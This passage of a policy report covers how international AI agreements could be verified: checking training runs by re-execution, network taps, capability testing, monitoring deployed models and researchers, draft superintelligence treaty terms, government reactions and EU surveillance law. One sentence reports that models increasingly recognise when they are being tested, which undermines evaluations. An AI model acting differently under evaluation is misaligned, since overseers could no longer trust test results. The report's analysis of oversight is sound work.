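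Repeating a job exactly is also difficult because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same question in 1,000 attempts, even though it was set to always pick the most likely next word. When they gave the checker the same random numbers as the company running the model, more than 98% of the tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, matched. The checker could then detect within 300 tokens that the company had secretly substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model. The method works for answers from a finished model, but re-running part of a training run is a separate problem.

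A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computer performed a calculation correctly and reveals nothing else about it, so in principle it would remove the need for a shared facility. But by an estimate that Karvonen and colleagues quote, proving one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares zero-knowledge proofs with the alternatives. Secure areas inside a chip are fast, but both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and China may be unwilling to trust an American one. Several companies could also run the same job and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest.

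Cankaya and colleagues designed a way for the host to keep its data until inspectors ask about a particular piece. A device on the cables between the data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. When they picked one, the host would send the matching records to the trusted facility.

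The host could also watch the line that carries the hashes out and confirm that the inspectors received nothing else. This is close to what Daley means by filterability, and the Soviets had no such assurance about the American X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out through the network. It isn't meant to catch every forbidden run, and other measures would have to stop someone from carrying a model out by hand.

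Cankaya and colleagues had not built the device when they published, and expected a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. Tapping the much faster connections between chips would catch more. But Cankaya's separate note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists basic open questions, including whether manufacturers could produce enough devices in time.

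Some of these methods are now being tested on real machines. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot by the hardware company that combines network taps with the method of Karvonen and colleagues on a rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring, and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo reported no results from either project. Even good results would have limited diplomatic value if only one side had taken part. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) point to the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested nuclear monitoring methods together during the Cold War. An AI version could avoid putting secrets at risk by using an unimportant model.

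### Why the evidence can vanish

Computing leaves nothing like the uranium dust or nerve-agent residue that earlier inspectors relied on. A finished job leaves some heat, which soon disperses, and data in the chip's memory, which the next job overwrites. The lasting evidence is mostly files that the host chose to keep, and the host could delete them in far less time than a state has to admit chemical weapons inspectors to a suspected site.

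Some evidence lies outside the operator's control, such as the electricity company's records and the memories of people who worked on a project. Inspectors could also hold hashes, or digital fingerprints, of records. A host that deleted a record would then be unable to produce a match, and the agreement could treat every missing record as a violation. This would in effect shift the burden of proof to the host, which would have to store enormous amounts of data safely for as long as the agreement required.

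These monitoring methods record only what happens after sensors are installed, whereas samples from North Korea revealed plutonium work done years before inspectors arrived. A state that trained a forbidden model the month before monitoring began would probably not be caught unless inspectors found the model itself or someone told them about it.

### Testing a model's abilities

Governments worry about what AI models can do, and limiting training runs is a crude way to control that. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers, before releasing a model widely, must test how much it would help someone acquire weapons of mass destruction. For such a test, Scher and Thiergart write, the testers must have the right model and not a weaker substitute, the process must be secure for both sides, and the tests must work.

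Engineers have made the most progress on security. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that can be set to run only software both sides have approved. It could also confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. Simple versions already exist, though they may not withstand an attack by a well-equipped state.

The tests themselves are even less reliable. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI abilities were still advancing faster than evaluators could measure them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Scher writes that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. A poor score might mean that the model is weak or that the testers prompted it badly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty,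 whose inspectors could take physical measurements that experts on both sides accepted.

Even with better security, the result of a test would itself be a secret. A score for finding weaknesses in software shows the testers how well the host can attack other countries' computers. Reporting only pass or fail, as in chemical sampling, would reveal less, but both sides would then have to agree on the pass mark and the questions, and questions about weapons may be too dangerous to share.

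### Watching models in use

Checking rules on how people use a finished model would mean examining its conversations. Scher describes automated filters that would check every request and answer for forbidden uses. Many AI companies already run such filters on their own services, so adding another forbidden use would be easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the filter covers every copy of the model would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights locked inside a few closely watched data centres, which would be impossible for models whose weights are already public.

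No arms inspection resembles this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares companies that rent out computing power to banks, because both are intermediaries. It notes that the comparison fails for an organisation that runs AI on its own machines, since no intermediary is involved. Banks also report suspicious payments to their own country's authorities, not to a rival's. An AI agreement could copy that by letting each government read its own alerts while foreign inspectors checked only that the filter was running. The inspectors would then have to trust each government to act on alerts about its own agencies.

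Inspectors could avoid reading anything if chips ran only approved models. The closest precedent Scher gives is the copy protection on films and music, which people have repeatedly broken. Approval would also require some confidence that a model can't do what is forbidden, so this approach has the same weaknesses as testing.

### Checking research, code and staff

Limits on computing don't stop researchers from finding better methods, which would let a cheater do more with fewer chips. Scher therefore considers how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research. Monitoring chips would miss much of this research. By one estimate he cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

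The people are easier to find than the experiments. Scher estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people matter, and lists 28 mechanisms, most of which would affect them or their employers. International auditors could work permanently inside AI companies, as US inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Software could monitor researchers' work computers. Inspectors could search homes and offices with a warrant from an international judge accepted by the host country. Scher also includes lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

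Whistleblower programmes demand much less of a state, because they need no new technology and no foreign access to buildings. A US programme for reporting financial wrongdoing pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests adding asylum for the informant's family. Baker and colleagues question how well such programmes would work against a small project with loyal staff. A government that encouraged its own scientists to report to an international body would also give up some control over what they disclose, which secretive states guard closely.

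Interviews are ready too, but it matters a great deal who attends them. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent abuse. UN torture monitors, however, insist on private interviews because people rarely accuse a government while its officials are listening. Governments also have serious reasons for wanting to be present. Iran, for example, has demanded guarantees about its scientists' safety.

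Together, these methods most resemble the inspections imposed on Iraq after its military defeat. Software could reduce the intrusion by scanning a company's code and reporting only violations, though inspectors would need proof that it had scanned all the code and that nobody had tampered with it or its inputs. As AI systems take over more of the research, monitoring them would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but a copied system is harder to find than a missing scientist. Scher warns that governments could misuse many of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk of misuse is greatest for the measures that involve people, which are also the ones governments could introduce soonest.

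### Small clusters and mobile devices

Every method that relies on large sites becomes less effective if training no longer needs them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how developers might spread a training run across many small clusters that they don't have to register. Governments could respond by lowering the size at which monitoring starts, which would make tracking harder and more intrusive, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers.

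Parshall worked out what it would take to search the United States for clusters as small as 16 H100s, the limit in a MIRI draft agreement. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 average homes. That is too much to hide in a house, and a business with such a steady load would stand out in the electricity records. But a cluster could go unnoticed behind the meter of a much larger customer. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites could conceal one, so inspectors would have to visit some of them at random.

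Inspectors need more visits to catch a smaller forbidden run, because it uses fewer sites and each is harder to find. Parshall calculates that for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, inspectors would need fewer than 3,000 visits a year for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and about 24,000 for one of 10<sup>25</sup>. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so a national agency could manage 24,000. An international agency would struggle, since that is about eight times the number of field verifications the IAEA made worldwide in 2025.

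Parshall assumes that every visit to a guilty site succeeds, that the cluster uses power from the grid, and that the electricity data are trustworthy. The last assumption is reasonable for a government searching its own country, but foreign inspectors would have to rely on data that the host could alter or get direct access to the whole country's electricity records. Parshall does not address privacy, which has already been disputed in Sacramento, where the electricity company gave police lists of heavy users to help them find cannabis growers and a digital-rights group sued. The customers on those lists averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the smallest AI cluster would draw.

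Mobile devices are even harder to inspect. A drone or a missile can carry its own AI chip, so inspectors have no data centre to visit and no distinctive power supply to look for. They could count the weapons, as they did under the INF Treaty, but they would learn nothing about the software that way. Better engineering could help them examine the software without copying it, but the owner could still install a different version as soon as they left. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons.

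## Draft AI agreements, and how governments and the public have responded

Researchers have begun to draft treaties that would turn these technical demands into legal duties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt, combining ideas from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention in a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, is the most detailed and most intrusive draft. Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until researchers know how to do so safely. They think this could take decades.

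### The superintelligence agreement

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body under them would do the daily work. Other states could join, but Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement by itself, and amendments take effect as soon as its members agree. States that join would therefore be consenting in advance to terms the United States and China could write later.

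Articles IV and V base their limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run and the number of chips in one place. The unit for chips is again Nvidia's H100.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No oversight |
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Report in advance, then wait for American and Chinese inspectors on site to approve |
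| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Only in a declared and monitored site |

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be of little use to a cheat because it would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. But Wasil and colleagues estimated that the largest training runs of 2024 were ten times the upper limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a state that signed would have to forbid its companies from doing training runs of a size they already carry out.

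A company planning a medium-sized training run would have to show inspectors all its code and training data. The inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building, but the technical body could demand copies of the model, including the finished one. Article X obliges that body to pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China, while Article XIII promises that no party will get access to a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. An American developer would want to know which article prevails before a Chinese official asked for its model. The potential loss is smaller than it seems, since a run small enough to be legal would probably produce a model well behind the best existing ones.

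Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move the chips into declared sites if necessary, and register their type, number and location. After that, moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the United States, which took 32 months to issue its rules for chemical inspections. This job is bigger, and the law would have to pass about eight times as fast.

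The rules for chip factories are stricter in one respect, because a factory that inspectors can't track would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan makes most of these chips, yet most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the deal under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Inspectors on site, and in the laboratory

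Article VII requires continuous checks at every declared site, by methods that include inspectors, cameras, power sensors and switches that would let the council turn chips off remotely. If the technical body cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to power them down. An April 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that international proposals of this kind rely on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Scher and colleagues would therefore keep inspectors on site until remote monitoring was secure. They expect that to take two to five years of research, plus time to fit the results to existing chips.

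Military and intelligence data centres would be monitored with more automated equipment and fewer foreign visitors. This concession is understandable, since the drafters recognise that such agencies may want no monitoring at all. But monitoring would then depend on the least proven technology in the places where a government would most plausibly hide a forbidden run.

The articles on research go well beyond any nuclear or chemical precedent. Article VIII restricts work on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread over scattered chips, and on better AI chips. States could not fund, host, teach or allow publication of any research that the technical body prohibits outright. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors permanently inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues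 cite the Additional Protocol as the precedent for interviews, but it lets IAEA inspectors talk to a plant's operators, which is a fairly weak basis for letting a rival's officials sit in a company's offices.

American law would be a further obstacle. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic "prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before it happens, which American courts very rarely allow. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not the model's weights. So Congress might be able to stop a company from releasing a model and still be unable to stop its engineers from publishing how they made it. Nuclear weapons design is a counterexample, because since 1946 American law has treated it as secret from the moment of discovery. But the government dropped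 its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether that rule is constitutional.

### Challenge inspections, and the price of refusing

Suspected sites outside the declared list come under Article X. On several points it is tougher than the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Superintelligence agreement |
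|---|---|---|
| Longest wait before inspectors enter | 108 hours after they land | 24 hours after the council's decision |
| Searches at the exits | Vehicles only | People and vehicles |
| Limit on inspections | None | 20 a year in each country |
| What launches one | A request, unless three quarters of the council object | A decision by the council, which must be unanimous |

The provision in the last row undoes much of the rest. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and the text doesn't bar an accused member from voting, so each could veto an inspection of itself. The host state must also approve the members of the inspection team, a right that Iran has used against experienced IAEA staff. To find hidden sites in each other's territory, the two powers would in practice rely on their intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom other parties would offer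 asylum.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book that argues for halting superintelligence. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a simple majority can order an inspection. On paper, this would let inspectors into a great power against its will. It would also make a great power much less likely to sign, and the two-member council seems a more realistic guess about what Washington and Beijing would accept.

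The penalties are the most unusual part. Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, and the other parties promise not to treat them as provocations. Scher and colleagues present them as a last resort, subject to review by the council, and argue that a threat works better when it is explicit. They also see an advantage in gathering chips into a few declared sites, where they are easier to disable. That will not reassure governments that saw Iran's declared nuclear sites bombed.

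A state that wanted to leave would also have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or destroy its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for this requirement. North Korea kept its reactors when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nothing in the nuclear record suggests that a state angry enough to leave would disarm first.

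Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign any of this soon, and write that the political will does not exist. They describe a hypothetical route in stages. The United States and China would first make joint declarations, then warn each other of large training runs, much as Daley proposes. They would test verification methods together before accepting limits. The early stages need almost no intrusion, and a government could support them while rejecting all the later ones.

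### Checking the regulator instead of the laboratory

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries on how well they regulate AI. It would assess national regulators and leave them to oversee the companies, so foreign inspectors would stay out of the laboratories. The proposal follows the model of civil aviation and, even more closely, that of the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short.

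Certified countries would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would refuse to import goods those countries made with AI, and could also refuse to sell them chips. To stay certified, a country might have to apply these restrictions itself. Getting enough treaty members to punish a violator is usually hard, but under this rule a member that wanted to be lenient would have to persuade the others to be lenient too, or lose its own certificate.

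This is much less intrusive than admitting inspectors, and Trager and colleagues designed it partly so that leading countries would not have to expose their companies' secrets. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor firms for them. But the scheme cannot catch a government that cheats on purpose. A certified regulator can ignore violations by the national champion, and assessors who never enter the laboratory would struggle to notice. The scheme also excludes all AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. In 2023 this was a reasonable way to make progress on civilian AI, the easier half of the problem. Now that the Pentagon buys from the leading American laboratories, it is harder to tell whether a given model is civilian or military.

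*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) sits between these two designs. It recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which national AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and audit the models above it, along with the developers' security and management. The institutes could order a pause if they judged the risks unacceptable. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers are. The paper lists routine and challenge on-site inspections, customs data and remote monitoring as possible ways to verify compliance, leaving negotiators to decide how intrusive verification would be. Much would depend on the institutes, which belong to governments. The American and British governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and they could presumably also tell the institutes what to look for.

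In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Development covers much more than the size of a training run, and the engineering studies suggest that auditing it requires reading code and talking to staff. The burden on a state would depend mainly on the auditor's nationality. American companies already let outside firms examine their accounts, and a licensed domestic auditor for AI would be a modest extension of that practice. An auditor who reported to Beijing would meet the same resistance as the inspectors in Article IX.

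### One international project

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider a more radical way to reduce inspection. If a single international organisation controlled the most advanced AI and nobody else could build it, monitoring could be less invasive. They see a possible loss of national sovereignty as the drawback.

A monopoly on large training runs would simplify inspection. When many countries may train some models and not others, inspectors have to look closely at each run to see whether it is allowed. Under a monopoly, any large run outside the joint project is a violation, so inspectors who detect one don't need to know its purpose. American officials reasoned similarly about nuclear energy in 1946. They doubted that inspectors could police national plants effectively, so the United States proposed that an international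 authority own or control the dangerous ones. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the United States keep its atomic bombs until the system was working and removed the veto over punishments.

Under an international monopoly, states would give up the right to build the technology themselves, a larger concession than privacy, and somebody would have to govern the project. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to tell whether a monopoly is the most feasible option, but their reading of history is discouraging for every alternative that requires intrusion. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They add that AI overlaps with hacking tools, which are useful only while secret. An inspector can count the shells in a depot without making them less dangerous, but a list of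 a country's cyber weapons helps its enemies defend against them.

| Design | Who would go inside | What stays closed | Main price for the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Resident inspectors, many of them American or Chinese | Parts of military and intelligence sites | No frontier training |
| Trager and colleagues | Assessors who visit the regulator | Laboratories, and all military AI | Lost trade if it fails certification |
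| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | National institutes, perhaps foreign inspectors | Undecided | Possible orders to pause |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues' monopoly | Fewer inspectors, looking for rival projects | Much ordinary computing | The right to build its own advanced AI |

### The objection that strict limits need worldwide surveillance

Critics of a halt often say that enforcing it would take a police state. In a June 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, the investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to intelligence agencies and police forces, described the usual answer to AI risk as a world government that controls all computers and logs every keystroke. He doubted that this was any safer than the AI. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued more carefully in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that a lasting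 pause would need something close to a world government, and that enforcement would have to get harsher as chips and methods improved.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would not affect most people directly, because it exempts anyone with 16 or fewer H100s and few people own $500,000 worth of AI chips. MIRI estimates that a single H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers.

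Barnett's version is much harder to answer, and the drafters' own figures show why. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. If that continued, the limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall to a third each year to give the same protection:

16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6 → 0.2 H100s

After four years, the limit would be around the power of a good home computer. Scher and colleagues say they do not know whether governments could monitor consumer computers, and that it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research, since the limit can stay where it is if the methods stop improving.

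The agreement avoids monitoring everyone's computers by monitoring the people who could make those computers dangerous. The drafters estimate that this means about 5,000 researchers at the leading companies. Including everyone who attends the main AI conferences would raise the number to about 70,000, and including hardware companies would raise it to around a million. Even that is far from surveillance of the whole world. But this approach depends on the ban working. If a few people with ordinary equipment made a discovery in a country that doesn't enforce the ban, the choice between lower limits and more danger would return.

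Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training, and propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and openness about how officials use those powers. They point out that the United States already runs extensive surveillance programmes, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts what nuclear scientists may publish. This is true, but it will hardly reassure a reader who dislikes those programmes. Their main reply is that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would control it. How persuasive this is depends almost entirely on whether the reader thinks superintelligence is likely soon. A reader who doesn't will see the agreement as a certain loss of liberty in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

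### What governments have said

Nobody has yet asked a government to open a data centre to inspectors, so official statements mainly show which wording governments are comfortable with, and perhaps which demands they would refuse first.

The United States has rejected international control of AI while talking to China about the technology. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN Security Council in September 2025. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. These positions are compatible if the system would verify only laboratories in other countries.

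The same pattern held in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he didn't say what these were. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). A channel for reporting incidents doesn't require inspectors, so an American president can accept one while rejecting everything in the drafts above.

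China speaks more favourably of international governance but is just as protective of its territory. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for AI that stays under human control and that people can review, monitor and trace. It also insists on respect for national sovereignty and does not propose foreign reviewers. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting repeated that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Chinese officials could meet that requirement entirely through their own regulators, so it would fit Trager and colleagues' scheme far better than it would fit a system of resident American inspectors.

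Some Chinese statements on AI have become more alarmed. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay is weak evidence that the leadership believes this. If it came to, the benefit of a deal would rise and China might tolerate more inspection, as Coe and Vaynman's model implies.

Smaller groups of states have promised more. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so some American companies have endorsed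 outside testing that their government has not. This matters because companies' objections helped defeat inspections for biological weapons. However, the wording lets each signatory decide when testing is appropriate.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Oversight could range from an expert panel that publishes reports to an inspectorate, and the UN's human-rights bodies show how different those are. A year is probably enough time to set up only the panel.

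### China and the alleged trackers in Nvidia's chips

In 2025 the Chinese government reacted to a proposed verification device for AI chips. In May, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to be able to report their location, mainly to stop smuggling to China. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking.

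Nvidia denied that its chips had any such features. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that building them in would be a gift to hackers. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20.

China treated the possibility of location checks on chips as a security threat, even though such checks reveal nothing about the work a chip is doing. The remote switches in Article VII of the superintelligence agreement would go much further, and Scher and colleagues even mention the option of each country installing switches that could destroy the other's clusters.

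The episode is limited evidence of how China would respond to monitoring under an international agreement, however, because the feature would have served American export controls and given China nothing in return. Beijing also had a commercial motive, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. It might respond differently to a device that both governments had designed and that also monitored American chips. The episode does suggest that neither side will accept monitoring hardware that the other has built alone, which supports the UN advisory board's idea of having several countries audit such equipment.

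### What the public has said

Few polls cover inspection. The closest is a 2024 survey of about 3,600 American registered voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Roughly three quarters, including majorities of both parties, said the United States should work to create an international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and inspect developers' compliance. About four in five supported a treaty against weapons that can fire without human control. Respondents read a short briefing and arguments for and against before answering, so their views are better informed than most poll responses, and somewhat unlike those of voters who have read nothing.

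The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe and controllable. The question did not cover ways of enforcing this, such as chip registers or interviews with researchers.

Neither poll included a question on whether Chinese officials should be allowed to work inside an American company, which is what Article IX would mean in practice. People can also support an agreement in principle and strongly oppose its details. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, and a year later Congress gave the president the power to turn the convention's inspectors away.

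## Whether domestic surveillance uses of AI could be covered

The draft agreements would mostly limit which AI systems states build, and would do little about how police or intelligence services use permitted systems on the state's own population.

### What AI adds to domestic surveillance

Four uses of AI by a state's own agencies raise the most concern. Live face recognition compares the faces passing a street camera with a list of wanted people. Social scoring rates people on their behaviour and lets the rating affect how they are treated in unrelated matters. Predictive policing forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Mass analysis of communications searches the messages, calls and movements of a whole population instead of those of named suspects.

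Governments watched their populations long before AI, but they needed a lot of staff to do it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million. Suppose a country has 100 million adults and each sends and receives 5,000 words a day. An officer who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading everything would take about 4.2 million officers. If one chip can process 10,000 tokens a second, at four tokens to every three words, the number of chips needed is

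(5×10<sup>11</sup> words × 4/3) ÷ (86,400 seconds × 10,000) ≈ 770

These figures are illustrative, and the speed assumes a fairly small model. But a cluster of 770 chips is less than a tenth of the size at which satellites reliably find a data centre, so outside monitoring would probably miss it.

### What the existing texts leave out

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contains the clearest rejection of these practices: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". All 193 UNESCO members adopted it, including China and Russia. The recommendation is not binding, has no inspectors and does not define mass surveillance, so a government can endorse it and describe its own camera surveillance as ordinary policing. The United States was not a member at the time, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of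 2026.

The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind its members. In the preamble, the text published by the Council of Europe (2024) opposes the use of AI for repression, including "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance". The articles that follow are much weaker:

- Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law, including human rights.
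- Article 3(4) leaves out national defence altogether.
- Article 16(4) requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights. It can assess the need and decide there is none.
- Articles 23 to 26 provide for meetings of the parties, a report within two years and then periodically, and an oversight body that each party sets up for itself. Nobody inspects anything.

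The convention also needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Eunews. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union has ratified, in May 2026. China and Russia have not signed. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exemptions as the usual compromise needed to satisfy many nations. If so, the concerns they address can't be the only thing holding governments back, since most have not ratified even with the exemptions.

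The EU will carry out the convention only through the AI Act and other existing EU law, under the decision that EU Monitor reproduces. The AI Act restricts police use of AI much more strictly than the convention does. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

| Police practice | Rule in the AI Act | What police may still do |
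|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in public places | Banned, with three exceptions | Look for victims and missing people, respond to a threat to life or of terrorism, and find suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Face recognition on recorded video | Allowed as a "high-risk" use | Search for suspects, usually with a court's or an official body's approval |
| Social scoring | Banned if the score leads to unjustified treatment or harm in an unrelated context | Use ratings for the purpose they were made for |
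| Predicting who will offend | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality | Support a human assessment that rests on facts, and forecast where crime will happen |
| Mass analysis of communications | No specific ban | Whatever privacy law allows |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the exceptions for live recognition narrow, and on paper they are. Under the Act's text in *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, the serious crimes must appear on a list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use any of the exceptions.

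In June 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, to 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The same package added two bans unrelated to surveillance, on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material (AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*).

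The largest gap in the AI Act is Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this exclusion also applies to the Act's bans. An intelligence service could therefore run live face recognition without breaching the Act, even where the police could not.

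The AI Act's national security exclusion may be narrower than it looks. In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a national security purpose does not by itself take a surveillance law outside EU law, at least where the law makes telephone and internet companies handle the data. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws may limit the exclusion, and that it is hard in practice to separate national security from public security, which the Act does cover. The exclusion could also be limited by its wording, since it applies only to systems used "exclusively" for purposes such as national security. A camera system used to catch both terrorists and burglars should therefore fall under the Act, but someone outside the security service would have to find out about its use against burglars.

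### How European courts changed American surveillance rules

Data protection provides the strongest example of states letting outsiders influence their intelligence agencies. EU law lets companies send personal data abroad freely only if the destination protects it to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how the agency collected data from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the agency could collect it. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which thousands of companies moved data from the EU to the United States. The EU and the United States negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in 2020. It found that American surveillance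 went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to complain to.

The court had no power over the National Security Agency, but it did have power over European data that American companies needed. More than 5,000 of those companies had relied on Privacy Shield. Meta warned investors that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe. When the United States and the European Union announced a deal in principle in March 2022, the White House noted that data flows supported an economic relationship worth $7.1 trillion.

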